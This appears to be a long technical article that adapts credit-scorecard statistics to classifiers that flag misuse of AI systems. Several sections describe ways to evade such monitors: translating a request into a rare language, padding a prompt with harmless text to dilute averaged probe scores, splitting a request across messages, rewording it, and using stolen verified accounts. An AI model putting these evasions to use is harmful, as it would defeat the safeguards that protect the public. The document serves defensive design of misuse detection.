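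People usually check the bins that software proposes by eye. In *Credit Scoring Walk-through*, the software proposed one bin for loans between $15,000 and $16,000 and another with only 32 cases. The paper replaced these with wider, evenly spaced bins because such narrow bins were likely to reflect chance, although the change lowered the information value (IV) of loan amount from 0.23 to 0.16.

Builders of credit scorecards follow conventions that *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* describes as best practice rather than regulation. Each bin should hold at least 5% of the cases and include cases from both classes, missing values should have their own bin, and risk should either only rise or only fall from one bin to the next.

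The 5% convention would remove the most informative row on the card. Ratings 3 and 4 together make up only 2.7% of the sample, so the builder would have to merge them with rating 2. The new bin would hold 90% of the harmful cases and 10% of the benign ones, for a WoE of 2.20. In the traffic, about one in 1,100 of the bin's conversations would be harmful, compared with one in 51 for rating 4 alone. When harm is rare, the number of harmful cases in a bin matters, not the bin's share of all cases.

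Missing values need care because a user may be able to cause them. For example, the extractor might time out on a very long message or fail to read encoded text. Szepannek notes that regulators may forbid lenders from improving an applicant's score because the applicant withheld information. In *Credit Scoring Walk-through*, applicants with no recorded occupation were the safest group, and the author suggests giving them a WoE of zero, or even treating them as the riskiest group, so that nobody gains by hiding their job. A misuse scorecard could treat unreadable messages the same way, regardless of their risk in the sample.

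### Binning as an optimisation problem

Choosing bins by hand is slow and may miss the best solution, especially when the bins must satisfy several rules. In *Optimal binning*, Navas-Palencia (2020) formulated the task as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Navas-Palencia also released a free solver named OptBinning.

The solver starts with n fine groups, or pre-bins. An unknown X_ij is 1 if pre-bin j belongs to the bin that ends with pre-bin i, and 0 if it doesn't. V_ij is the IV that a bin running from pre-bin j to pre-bin i would contribute. The solver looks for the zeros and ones that

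maximise: sum over i of [ V_ii X_ii + sum over j < i of (V_ij − V_i,j+1) X_ij ]

Most of this cancels. For a bin that runs from pre-bin 3 to pre-bin 5, only V_53 is left, so the whole expression is just the total IV. The main constraints are:

- sum over i of X_ij = 1, so every pre-bin belongs to exactly one bin
- X_ij ≤ X_i,j+1, so a bin has no gaps and only neighbours can merge
- b_min ≤ sum over i of X_ii ≤ b_max, which limits the number of bins
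- r_min X_ii ≤ sum over j of r_j X_ij ≤ r_max X_ii, which limits the number of cases in each bin, where r_j is the number in pre-bin j

Two more constraints like the last one limit the harmful and benign cases separately. The builder can also require harm rates to differ significantly between neighbouring bins, or to rise steadily from bin to bin.

Merging bins never raises the information value (IV), so without limits the solver would keep every pre-bin. The limits largely determine the result, so an auditor should ask to see them along with the bins.

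The method is fast because the solver calculates V for every possible bin in advance. With 20 pre-bins there are only 210 possible bins, although there are 524,288 ways to divide the range into bins. After the initial count, the size of the dataset hardly affects the running time. Navas-Palencia binned the average age of accounts for 10,459 credit records in 0.08 seconds. The default rate fell from 82% in the bin with the newest accounts to 35% in the one with the oldest, and the IV was about 0.29. But with 100 pre-bins and a rule that let the rate rise and then fall, two solvers had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

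### Two harmful cases in a bin

A solver can find the bins that best fit the sample, but it cannot make a small sample reliable. Sudjianto and Burakov give the standard error of a bin's WoE as

standard error = √(1 / harmful cases in the bin + 1 / benign cases in the bin)

In a bin with 100 harmful cases and 90,000 benign ones, the weight of evidence has a standard error of 0.1, or about three points on a scale where 20 points double the odds. With only two harmful cases, the standard error is 0.7, or about 20 points, and the true odds could easily be four times higher or lower than the estimate. Collecting more benign conversations would barely reduce this error, because nearly all of it comes from the small number of harmful cases.

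Few operators will have 1,000 harmful examples of one kind. For biological weapons, an operator might have only 20. The next table compares the full sample with one that has 20 harmful cases in the same proportions.

| Rating | Harmful cases (of 1,000) | Standard error, points | Harmful cases (of 20) | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100 | 2.9 | 2 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 200 | 2.1 | 4 | 14.4 |
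| 3 | 300 | 1.8 | 6 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.5 | 8 | 10.4 |

If a reviewer changed one of the two harmful labels in the smaller sample's lowest bin to benign, the bin would lose about 20 points. The builder needs about 32 harmful cases in a bin to keep its points within ten of the true value 95% of the time. That count would be a better minimum per bin for OptBinning than 5% of the sample.

Scarcity also makes useless predictors look useful. If a predictor carries no information at all, its IV still averages roughly

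(number of bins − 1) × (1 / harmful cases + 1 / benign cases)

With ten bins, 100 harmful cases and 100,000 benign ones, a useless predictor has an expected information value (IV) of 0.09, and about a third of such predictors would pass the common requirement of an IV above 0.1. In simulations by Rojas and colleagues, almost 40% of useless predictors passed this requirement when one class was very rare.

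Rojas and colleagues therefore propose a significance test in place of the fixed threshold. On online payment data, the test kept 42 predictors that the threshold rejected, and the precision of a fraud classifier rose from 87.1% to 88.5%. Sudjianto and Burakov propose a similar test. Both tests assume that the IV of a useless predictor follows a normal distribution centred on zero, which can't be right, since the IV is never negative. A chi-squared test on the counts avoids this problem.

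### Empty bins and smoothing

If a bin has no harmful cases, its weight of evidence is the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Suppose a scorecard uses conversation language as a predictor, and all 200 Icelandic conversations in the sample are benign. At the sample's average rate, we would expect about two of them to be harmful, with a 14% chance of seeing none. The sample is therefore very weak evidence that Icelandic conversations are less likely to be harmful than those in other languages.

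The usual remedy is to replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends heavily on which number is used. With 0.5, Icelandic gets −40 points. *Weight-of-evidence through shrinkage and spline binning for interpretable nonlinear classification* (Raymaekers, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2021) uses 0.01 by default, which would give −153 points and cancel out a specificity rating of 4. Anyone who discovered this could lower a harmful request's score by translating it into Icelandic.

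Raymaekers and colleagues also smooth the estimates by pulling each bin's harmful share towards the average:

smoothed share = (1 − b) × bin's share + b × overall share

The weight b lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the bin is small and noisy and smaller when the bins really differ from one another. If b were one third, Icelandic would still get −32 points after the offset of 0.01.

They tested this on 6,669 card payments, of which 73 were fraudulent. A regression with a separate weight for each country had an AUROC of 0.831 on the test half. WoE raised it to 0.925, and smoothing raised it to 0.928. WoE accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the 0.003 from smoothing could easily be luck, since the test half had only a few dozen frauds. For misuse detection, smoothing may be more useful for preventing extreme point values that an attacker could exploit than for improving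 accuracy.

### FICO's home-equity loans

Lenders have faced the same shortage. FICO's *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* describes a home-equity loan portfolio with a default rate of 0.2%. Lending had slowed after the recession, and the sample contained few defaults. The WoE fluctuated noisily from bin to bin, and the resulting scorecard was weak.

The analysts then tried a tree ensemble, which averages the scores of many small decision trees. Each tree used only part of the data and a few predictors, which made it easier to keep enough good and bad cases in every branch. The ensemble predicted better than the scorecard, but nobody could explain its decisions to a borrower.

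So FICO used the ensemble to build a set of scorecards, one for each segment of customers. Instead of counting defaults in each bin, the analysts estimated the WoE from the ensemble's scores for the people in it. Here too, FICO reports that little predictive power was lost. *How to Build Credit Risk Models Using AI and Machine Learning* reports a 20% gain in KS over a traditional scorecard. KS is the largest gap between the shares of bad and good cases that fall below the same score. FICO gives neither the KS values nor the number of defaults, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was or how few defaults the method can work with.

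The method could help because it makes a bin's estimate depend less on any single label. Suppose a bin has 5,000 conversations and two harmful labels. The teacher uses the other predictors to estimate the probability that each conversation is harmful. Most of these probabilities are close to zero, but a few dozen are higher, and together they add up to 3.4. Using 3.4 instead of 2 gives the bin about 15 more points.

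The teacher has to score conversations it was not trained on, since otherwise it may repeat their labels. A builder can divide the data into five parts, train the teacher on four, have it score the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) requires this when large pretrained models for tabular data are used to train smaller ones. In that paper, decision-tree students kept the teacher's calibration reasonably well, while small neural networks did not. The paper did not test scorecards.

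A teacher model trained on the same 20 harmful examples makes better use of them but adds no new information about harm. However, any model that outputs probabilities can be the teacher (*Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context*, 2022). An AI company could use the neural misuse classifier it already runs, which may have been trained on far more examples. Scoring millions of unlabelled conversations with that classifier would almost eliminate the sampling error in each bin.

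The card would reproduce the teacher's errors. If the neural classifier scores every mention of a pathogen too high, the card will give that row too many points, and the tiny standard errors will make the number look trustworthy. An auditor could confirm that the card matches the classifier closely without knowing whether either detects harm. The operator would need to test the card on the few conversations that people have confirmed as harmful, and keep those conversations out of the teacher's training data.

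### What binning throws away

A scorecard can give quite different points to neighbouring values on either side of a cut. If one bin ends at 30 days, an account can lose 15 points overnight. Binning usually reduces overall accuracy only slightly, according to Szepannek, and can even help when data is scarce. In an experiment by Raymaekers and colleagues that used only the continuous predictors in the fraud data, smooth curves had an AUROC of 0.919 and the same curves cut into steps had 0.925. The steps did no visible harm, but the test half of the data was too small to show that they are better.

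Losing information from combinations of predictors is more serious, because builders bin each predictor separately and the card can only add the results. An IT administrator may ask how to install software on somebody else's phone, and a developer may ask how to hide an app's icon. Someone who asks for both at once may well want to spy on a partner, but the card gives that person only the sum of two modest scores. FICO found that combining how recently and how often customers used a credit card made a model about 10% better at predicting which customers would leave.

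A builder who knows that certain facts matter in combination can give the combination its own row. Segmented scorecards use a separate card for each domain, such as cybersecurity or biology, so the same fact can be worth different points on each. Either method divides the harmful examples among more bins. An operator with 20 harmful examples and four segments would have about five per card, which is too few even for a single bin.

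## Monotone constraints and the evasions they block

When harmful examples are scarce, chance alone can put a scorecard's points in the wrong order. Suppose a card uses the number of earlier flags on an account, and the labelled sample has 20 harmful conversations and 100,000 benign ones.

| Flags in the past 90 days | Benign cases | Harmful cases | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95,000 | 10 | −19 |
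| one | 4,000 | 5 | 53 |
| two | 600 | 4 | 101 |
| three or more | 400 | 1 | 73 |

On this card, a third flag lowers the score by 28 points, as if it made the account safer. The data barely support that, because the last bin contains only one harmful conversation. A monotone constraint prevents such reversals.

Formally, let x and x′ be the predictor values of two conversations. If x′ is at least as high as x in every constrained predictor and equal to it in all the others, then

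score(x) ≤ score(x′)

If risk falls as a predictor rises, as with account age, the builder first reverses the predictor's scale. A scorecard only adds up points, so it satisfies the monotone constraint if the points for each constrained predictor never fall from one bin to the next. An auditor can check this by reading down the table.

### Putting the points in order

The simplest remedy is to merge the bins that are out of order. Merging the last two gives a bin with 5 harmful cases and 1,000 benign ones, which scores 93 points, so the column becomes −19, 53, 93. Navas-Palencia's solver can do this automatically, and the builder can set a minimum rise in the harm rate from one bin to the next.

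The builder can also put the constraint into the fitting itself. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) does so by replacing bins with one-sided conditions. An account with two flags meets the conditions "at least one" and "at least two", and collects the points for both:

points = −19 + 72 × [at least one flag] + 40 × [at least two flags] + 0 × [at least three flags]

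Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the fitting procedure allows no negative weights on these conditions, another flag can never lower the score. In the first table, the third flag had a weight of −28. The constraint sets that weight to zero, which has the same effect as merging the last two bins.

A builder who uses weight of evidence also has to check the sign of each multiplier. When two predictors overlap heavily, logistic regression may give one of them a negative multiplier, which would reverse the order of the points in a correctly ordered column.

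### What the constraint costs lenders

Lenders want their models to make sense to applicants and regulators. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* warns that without the monotone constraint, a model could rate someone with a long credit history as riskier than someone with a short one. The lender might then have to give the long history as a reason for refusing the loan, which would sound absurd and could break fair-lending rules. The constraint also makes a card more stable, because a few unlucky cases can't reverse the order of its points when the lender refits it.

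The constraint may reduce accuracy very little. In the same paper, a constrained additive model did about as well on the HELOC home-equity data as an unconstrained logistic regression on the same conditions, and about as well as several neural networks.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotone constraints lowered AUROC on five credit datasets, using boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On the two largest datasets, with 105,000 and 829,347 training cases, AUROC fell by 0.2% or less. It fell most, by 2.0% to 2.9% depending on the software, on a dataset of Polish company bankruptcies with 7,352 training cases, where Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 predictors.

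The Polish data also had the lowest rate of bad outcomes of the five datasets, at 4.7%, and the constraint reduced performance there more than AUROC suggests. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of flags that are correct, fell by 14% to 16%. We can't tell from one dataset whether rarity caused the drop, since the small sample and the many constrained predictors could also explain it. But anyone who constrains a misuse classifier should measure the loss of precision, because it may be large even when AUROC drops only slightly.

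### Attackers who can only add

In malware detection, the constraint is instead used to block evasion. An attacker can easily add things to a malicious program to make it look harmless, such as library functions it never uses, but removing a function the program needs would break it. The constraint ensures that additions never lower the score, so they don't help the attacker.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built a detector on this asymmetry. They sorted yes-or-no features by the direction in which an attacker could easily change them, and dropped those that an attacker could set at will, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. Because an attacker can easily swap one packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) for another, they replaced the separate features for each packer with a single feature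 for any packer. They also turned counts of file operations into conditions such as "at least 32 files opened", much like the one-sided conditions in the credit model.

Incer and colleagues used data on more than a million programs. At a false positive rate of about 1%, their monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware and an ordinary one caught 74.6%. They call the difference the cost of security, but the ordinary detector also had about twice as many features, so the constraint accounts for only part of the gap.

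Microsoft added monotone logistic regressions to its Defender antivirus in late 2018. They detected less malware overall than the unconstrained models, so Microsoft ran both kinds together. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotone models blocked malware that the others missed. This is strong evidence that a simple constrained model can be useful in production, at least alongside a more accurate one.

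### The proof and its partial converse

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the argument in general form. Let P be a program and P′ any version of it that the attacker can produce. The extractor φ turns a program into predictor values, and f turns those values into a score. The detector is robust if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every P′.

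Suppose the attacker's changes can only raise the predictors, and f is monotone. Then

φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and therefore f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′))

If P was above the cutoff, P′ is too. This holds even if the attacker knows every weight in the model and makes as many changes as they like.

The proof requires both the extractor and the score to be monotone. Gimenez and colleagues point out that histograms usually aren't, because adding new material lowers the proportion of everything else. A misuse scorecard has the same problem if it uses the share of messages that ask for working code, since a user can reduce that share by sending unrelated messages. The number of messages that ask for code would be a safer predictor.

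Gimenez and colleagues also prove, as a partial converse, that one can rewrite any robust detector as a monotone function of suitably transformed predictors. (Their proof assumes that the score never falls, while their definition of robustness only requires it to stay above the cutoff, but the argument still works if one applies it to the yes-or-no decision.) In principle, then, requiring a monotone form excludes no robust detector. But the transformation may do all the classifying. In the extreme case, the only transformed predictor is the original detector's output, and the monotone function just repeats it. An auditor would learn nothing from a scorecard whose only row is a neural network's decision.

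Their experiments show that the effect of monotone constraints depends heavily on the predictors. With a standard feature set that includes many fragile features, constraining a neural network lowered its AUROC from 0.916 to 0.874. They also ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples, and the constraint reduced the share of samples for which every attack failed from 82.0% to 71.5%.

They then added a layer that learns from examples of attacks which combinations of features an attacker can't lower. For instance, an attacker may replace one Windows function with an equivalent one, which lowers the count of the first and raises the count of the second but leaves their sum unchanged. With both this layer and the constraint, AUROC was 0.930 and 96.0% of the samples withstood every attack.

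The researchers also chose 40 features by hand that are hard for an attacker to lower. Monotone boosted trees on these features resisted every attack, but their AUROC was only 0.762. Unconstrained trees on the same features had an AUROC of 0.923 and resisted 99% of attacks. Against these attacks, choosing the right features provided nearly all the protection. The constraint added a guarantee against future attacks of the same kind but made the classifier much less accurate.

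### Keeping the strongest evidence

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, try to lower that price with MalSets, a detector for Android malware. It treats an app as a set of strings, such as the permissions that the app requests. An ordinary linear detector adds up one weight per string, so enough harmless strings with negative weights can cancel the malicious ones. MalSets instead converts each string separately into a list of 200 numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position:

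r_j(S) = maximum of φ_j(s) over all strings s in the app S

score(S) = b + sum over j of w_j × r_j(S), with no w_j below zero

Another string can raise a maximum or leave it alone, but can't lower it. Since no weight is negative, the score can't fall either.

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 Google Play apps. They trained on apps from 2021 and tested over 30 months up to December 2024, with monthly updates. Attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. The table shows F1 on unattacked apps and the share of F1 that each type of model lost to the constraint.

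| Type of model | F1 without constraint | F1 with constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

No attack succeeded against any of the constrained models. Without the constraint, an attacker who knew the whole model got at least 96% of the detected malware past each of them. The constraint still lowered MalSets' F1 by a fifth. But MalSets started with a higher F1, and even with the constraint it did better on unattacked apps than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison. The linear model is the closest to a scorecard, and its constrained F1 of 23.6 is poor.

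In one control experiment, Herzog and colleagues constrained only the output layer of the neural network and left its earlier layers free. The best-informed attacker still evaded the network every time. A scorecard that adds up a language model's ratings could be just as easy to evade, even if its points are perfectly ordered, if harmless text lowers those ratings.

### Padding a prompt with harmless text

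The same attack works on language. As Herzog and colleagues recount, Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that spammers could get past filters by adding words common in legitimate email. Similarly, a user today can hide a harmful request in a very long prompt.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether activation probes can find such requests. The probes use Gemini's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them, including the three below, only on shorter prompts. To make the long harmful test prompts, they added open-source code and put the harmful request at the start, the end or just before the last block of code. The long benign prompts combined ordinary coding requests with code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

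| Probe | How it combines the tokens | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | average over the whole prompt | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | sum of 20 separate maxima | 0% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe | highest weighted average over any 10 consecutive tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Averaging token scores fails because harmless text dilutes a harmful request. Suppose the cutoff is 0 and a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5. If the user adds 900,000 tokens of code that score −1 each, the average drops from 5 to −0.999, which is below the cutoff, although the request is unchanged and the maximum is still 5.

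But with a maximum, each additional harmless token is another chance for a false flag. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the cutoff, the probe would flag 0.1% of benign prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000. The researchers had set the cutoffs on short prompts, which probably explains much of the 82%. An operator could raise the cutoff for longer prompts, but users could then escape detection by adding text, which the maximum was meant to prevent.

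As a compromise, the selected probe averages over ten tokens to smooth out isolated spikes, then takes the maximum so that distant padding can't dilute the result. Words inserted into the middle of the request could still dilute it.

Even a probe that takes a plain maximum has a weaker guarantee than MalSets, which encodes each string on its own. In a language model like Gemini, a token's activations depend on the text before it. The maximum can't fall when padding is added after a request, because the request's activations stay the same, but padding added before the request can change them, and then the proof no longer applies.

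### Scoring a conversation as it grows

A scorecard could rate each message separately and use the highest rating so far for each predictor, so that no later message could lower the score. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) proposes the same for running programs, where each new line in the activity log can only raise the estimated probability of malware. The system can act as soon as the score crosses the cutoff, because nothing later can reverse the decision.

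However, rating each message separately would miss a user who spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The operator could instead have the extractor reread the whole conversation after every message and keep the highest rating. This might catch the gradual build-up, but a reassuring introduction could then lower every rating that follows.

Mistakes would also accumulate. If the extractor wrongly scores one in 1,000 harmless messages as a 4 for operational specificity, about 10% of harmless 100-message conversations will end up with a 4. The operator would need a much more accurate extractor for long conversations than for short ones.

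### Removing and rewording evidence

The guarantee covers only additions, but a user can also reword a request. Malware has to keep the functions it calls, whereas a request only has to be understandable, so a user who wants a keystroke recorder can describe it in other words. Adding the counts of two interchangeable Windows functions prevents evasion by swapping one for the other, but nobody can list every way to phrase a request. A language model that rates meaning can group some rewordings together, but there is no proof of which ones it will recognise.

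Some evidence may be harder to remove. The user eventually needs working code, so rewording the request might change a rating of the AI system's reply less than a rating of the request.

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) show that a detector can also withstand limited removals. They trained a neural network on PDF files and formally verified its classifications against every insertion or deletion within certain parts of a document. On average over three such tests, 92.27% of the malicious files would still be detected after any such change. The network's overall accuracy was 99.74%, with a false positive rate of 0.56%.

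On a scorecard, the same check takes only arithmetic. Suppose a conversation has 300 points and the cutoff is 266, the score that corresponded to even odds in the earlier example. If the user disguises the request so well that its specificity rating drops from 4 to the lowest bin, the conversation loses 216 points and falls to 84, well below the cutoff. Users gain the most by disguising the rows that carry the most points, so an operator may want to cap the points from any single row.

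### Evidence in the user's favour

Some predictors may not be monotone in risk. Koklev left credit predictors unconstrained when the evidence about their direction was mixed. In misuse detection, the technical skill shown in a question might be such a predictor, if beginners are mostly curious, experts are mostly at work and the riskiest users are in between. Navas-Palencia's solver can fit a peak like this, but a user could then lower the score by adding jargon. Merging all the bins from the peak upwards would prevent that, but it would treat many experts as more suspicious than they are.

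Mitigating evidence creates a similar conflict. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own networks, may explain this before asking for an exploit. If nothing a user adds can lower the score, the explanation can't help. Ignoring it makes sense because anyone can type the same sentence, but it also makes honest testers more likely to be wrongly flagged. Herzog and colleagues note that if only benign evidence separates harmless apps from malware, a monotone detector can't flag the malware without flagging the harmless apps too. Similarly, benign evidence may sometimes be all that separates the security lecturer from the jealous partner.

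The operator could restore mitigating evidence with signed predictors, which subtract points for facts that are difficult to fake, such as an identity check through an employer. Incer and colleagues did something similar with digital signatures. They counted signatures only from signers who had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones, then checked the list of signers by hand. An attacker can remove such a signature but can't easily obtain one, so the detector stays robust to changes that are easy to make.

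That assumption can fail. Microsoft reports that attackers have impersonated legitimate businesses to get trusted certificates, and that a variant of the LockerGoga ransomware carried a trusted signature. Microsoft's monotone models ignored certificates, so they could still catch such programs. Verified accounts at an AI company would probably attract the same kind of fraud. If verification takes 80 points off the score, it divides the estimated odds of harm by 16, even when the person using the account has stolen it.

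Incer and colleagues also tested a compromise that flags a program if either the ordinary or the monotone detector flags it. It caught 73% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, almost as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56% by itself, and attackers could not undo those detections with any easy change to a program.

A scorecard could apply this idea with two cutoffs. The operator might flag any conversation that scores at least 250 points after deductions or at least 300 before them. Deductions could then raise a user's effective cutoff by at most 50 points. A stolen account would help an attacker less, but a verified virologist whose ordinary work scores 310 would still trigger a flag every time.

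## Fitting the model and setting the threshold when harm is rare

The cutoffs of 250 and 300 points in the last example were arbitrary. To choose a cutoff properly, an operator needs a card whose total represents the real odds of harm and must decide how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss.

### Fitting on a sample

To fit the card on all the invented traffic, the extractor would have to rate ten million conversations, so the operator uses the enriched sample of 1,000 harmful and 100,000 benign ones. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, use Bayes' rule to show what this does. If the operator keeps a harmful conversation with probability a₁ and a benign one with probability a₀, then for any conversation

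log-odds in the sample = log-odds in the traffic + ln(a₁ / a₀)

Here a₁ is 1 and a₀ is about 0.01, so the log-odds are 4.61 too high for every conversation in the sample, which overstates the odds of harm a hundredfold. The operator subtracts 4.61 from the fitted constant, which lowers the overall log-odds from −4.61 to −9.21, and doesn't change the points in the bins. On a scale where 20 points double the odds, the correction equals 133 points.

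The operator could instead count each benign conversation in the sample 100 times during fitting. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that both methods find the right weights in large samples if the model is correct, and that correcting the constant is at least as precise as counting conversations repeatedly. The operator could also keep all the benign conversations and copy the harmful ones many times, but Wang shows that this takes more computing and can make the weights less precise.

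### A thousand cases' worth of information

Wang's main result concerns how much a large dataset with few harmful cases can teach a model. If n₁ is the number of harmful cases, θ the true weights and θ̂ the fitted ones, then as the data grow and harm becomes rarer,

√n₁ × (θ̂ − θ) → a normal distribution with mean zero and fixed variance

The errors in a scorecard's points depend on the number of harmful examples, not the total number of conversations. To halve them, the operator needs four times as many harmful examples.

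An operator can therefore discard most benign conversations with almost no loss of precision, as long as the remaining ones far outnumber the harmful ones. That condition can fail in a single row even when it holds for the whole sample. The example sample has 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, but the row for a specificity rating of 4 has 400 harmful conversations and only 200 benign ones. The standard error of that row is 2.5 points, but it would be 1.5 if the operator kept all 19,998 benign conversations with this rating. Li, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, also warn against treating the extra benign cases as useless.

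Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, propose drawing benign cases unevenly, with more from the types that a rough first model considers risky. They tested this on data about clicks on web content, with more than 0.3 trillion cases. In the invented example, the operator might keep every benign conversation rated 4 and about 40,000 of those rated 3, 27,000 of those rated 2 and 13,000 of the rest. The sample would be no larger than before, but the top row would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The correction now differs between conversations:

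log-odds in the sample = log-odds in the traffic − ln(chance of keeping a benign conversation of this type)

The fitting procedure adds this known quantity to each conversation's log-odds while it estimates the weights. But someone has to rate all the traffic before drawing the sample, so the method makes sense only if that first rating takes very little compute.

### A correction for small samples

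Logistic regression also tends to underestimate rare risks when it has few harmful cases. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng published a correction in 2001. For a model with only a constant, the average error is

bias ≈ (p − ½) / (n × p × (1 − p)) ≈ −1 / (2 × number of harmful cases)

where n is the number of conversations and p the share that is harmful. The error arises because the logarithm is a curve. If a count comes out too low by chance, its logarithm falls by more than it would rise after an equally large error in the other direction.

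With more predictors, each conversation gets an adjustment equal to (p − ½) times the variance of its fitted log-odds, where p is now that conversation's fitted probability. The builder then regresses these adjustments on the predictors, weighting each conversation by p(1 − p). The coefficients from this second regression estimate the bias in the model's weights, and the builder subtracts each one from the corresponding weight.

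For a bin with five expected harmful cases, the bias is about −0.1, or three points, and the standard error is about 13 points. The correction is easy to apply, but it leaves the much larger standard error, so it can't replace more examples.

King and Zeng also correct the predicted probability, because uncertainty about the log-odds raises the average probability when harm is rare:

corrected p = p + (½ − p) × p × (1 − p) × variance of the log-odds

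With five harmful cases, the variance is about 0.2, and an estimate of 1% becomes 1.1%. An operator who skipped both corrections would slightly underestimate the risk in the bins where it has seen the least harm.

### Only the averages of the harmful cases matter

The statistician Art Owen examined in 2007 what happens when the number of harmful cases stays fixed and the number of benign ones grows without limit. The constant falls towards minus infinity, but the other weights settle at finite values. In the limit, as Fithian and Hastie describe Owen's result, logistic regression is equivalent to fitting an exponential family model to the rare class. If x is the list of a conversation's predictor values, the fitted weights β satisfy

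average of x over harmful cases = Σ x e^(β·x) / Σ e^(β·x), with both sums over benign cases

The right-hand side is an average over benign conversations, weighted toward those with high scores. The harmful conversations appear only on the left, as an average, so two sets of them with the same average produce the same scorecard, however different they are otherwise.

This is a good reason to use bins. Suppose half the harmful requests come from accounts opened yesterday and half from stolen accounts that are ten years old. Their average age is five years, and a regression on age in days would use nothing else about them. If each bin has its own yes-or-no predictor, the averages are the shares of harmful cases in each bin, so the fit reflects both groups.

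Binning doesn't let the limiting card capture combinations of features. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 harmful conversations have a specificity rating of 4 and 400 come from new accounts. The limiting card would be identical whether these were the same 400 conversations or two groups with no overlap.

Owen's result holds only when all the fitted probabilities are small. In the enriched sample, a rating of 4 means a two-thirds probability of harm, so the card fitted to that sample can differ from one fitted to all the traffic.

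### How sampling can reverse a weight

The difference can be large when the model is wrong, and an additive scorecard is always at least slightly wrong. Fithian and Hastie invent a rare disease to show this. Half the population eats oatmeal and a tenth has a family history of the disease. The true log-odds of disease are:

| | No family history | Family history |
|---|---|---|
| No oatmeal | −5 | −4 |
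| Oatmeal | −10 | −1 |

Oatmeal protects most people but is dangerous for those with a family history, and an additive model can give it only one weight. On the full population, logistic regression gives oatmeal a weight of 1.4, which would be 40 points on the card's scale. On a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the weight is −0.83, or −24 points, even after the correction to the constant.

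Logistic regression gives the most weight to cases with predicted probabilities near one half. In the full population, people who have a family history and eat oatmeal are closest to that point. The balanced sample raises everyone's log-odds, which gives people without a family history more weight in the fit.

For a misuse card, a fit that reflects the full traffic is usually preferable, because the operator will use the card on that traffic. The weighted method is safer here because its objective matches the full-data objective on average, as Li, Zhu and Wang explain, but its estimates are less precise. Fithian and Hastie instead use a rough first model to estimate each conversation's probability of harm, p̃, then keep harmful conversations with probability 1 − p̃ and benign ones with probability p̃. In the invented traffic, this would keep about 990 of each. If the additive model is correct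 and the first model is good, the fitted weights have only twice the variance of a fit on all ten million conversations. If the additive model is wrong, the method still finds the best additive approximation, provided that the first model is close to it.

An auditor should therefore ask how the operator drew the sample. Two honest builders with the same traffic and scorecard rows could assign different points to a row, or even points with opposite signs, if one sampled 100 benign conversations for each harmful one and the other sampled equal numbers of both.

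### What class weights do to probabilities

Software for logistic regression often has an option to balance the classes, which gives each harmful case a larger weight so that both classes count equally. If the weight is w, a bin with h harmful and b benign conversations gets

log-odds = ln(w × h / b) = ln(h / b) + ln w

On the full invented traffic, w would be 9,999. For a rating of 4, the true probability of harm is 1.96%, but the balanced model would estimate it as 99.5%.

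If the operator also used the common default of flagging everything above 50%, the card would flag every conversation rated 2 or more. That is about a million conversations, of which 900 are harmful. The ranking would still be right, but the probabilities and the cutoff would be badly wrong.

Subtracting ln w, here 9.21, from the constant undoes the distortion. As with sampling, it doesn't undo the effect on the other weights when the additive model is wrong. A reader of the finished card alone would not notice a missing correction, because the points look normal. They would have to compare the predicted probabilities with the harm rate in a random sample of traffic.

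### When a flag is worth its cost

Once the probabilities are right, the operator has to decide what to do with them. Let p be the probability that a conversation is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the conversation has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper if

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which means p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

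If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag every request with a predicted probability of harm above 1%. The threshold depends only on that ratio, so nobody has to measure how bad either error is on its own.

The next table applies the rule to the specificity rating alone. The second column gives the number of benign conversations per harmful one at each rating. Flagging a rating is worthwhile if missing a harmful conversation is more than that many times as bad as flagging a benign one.

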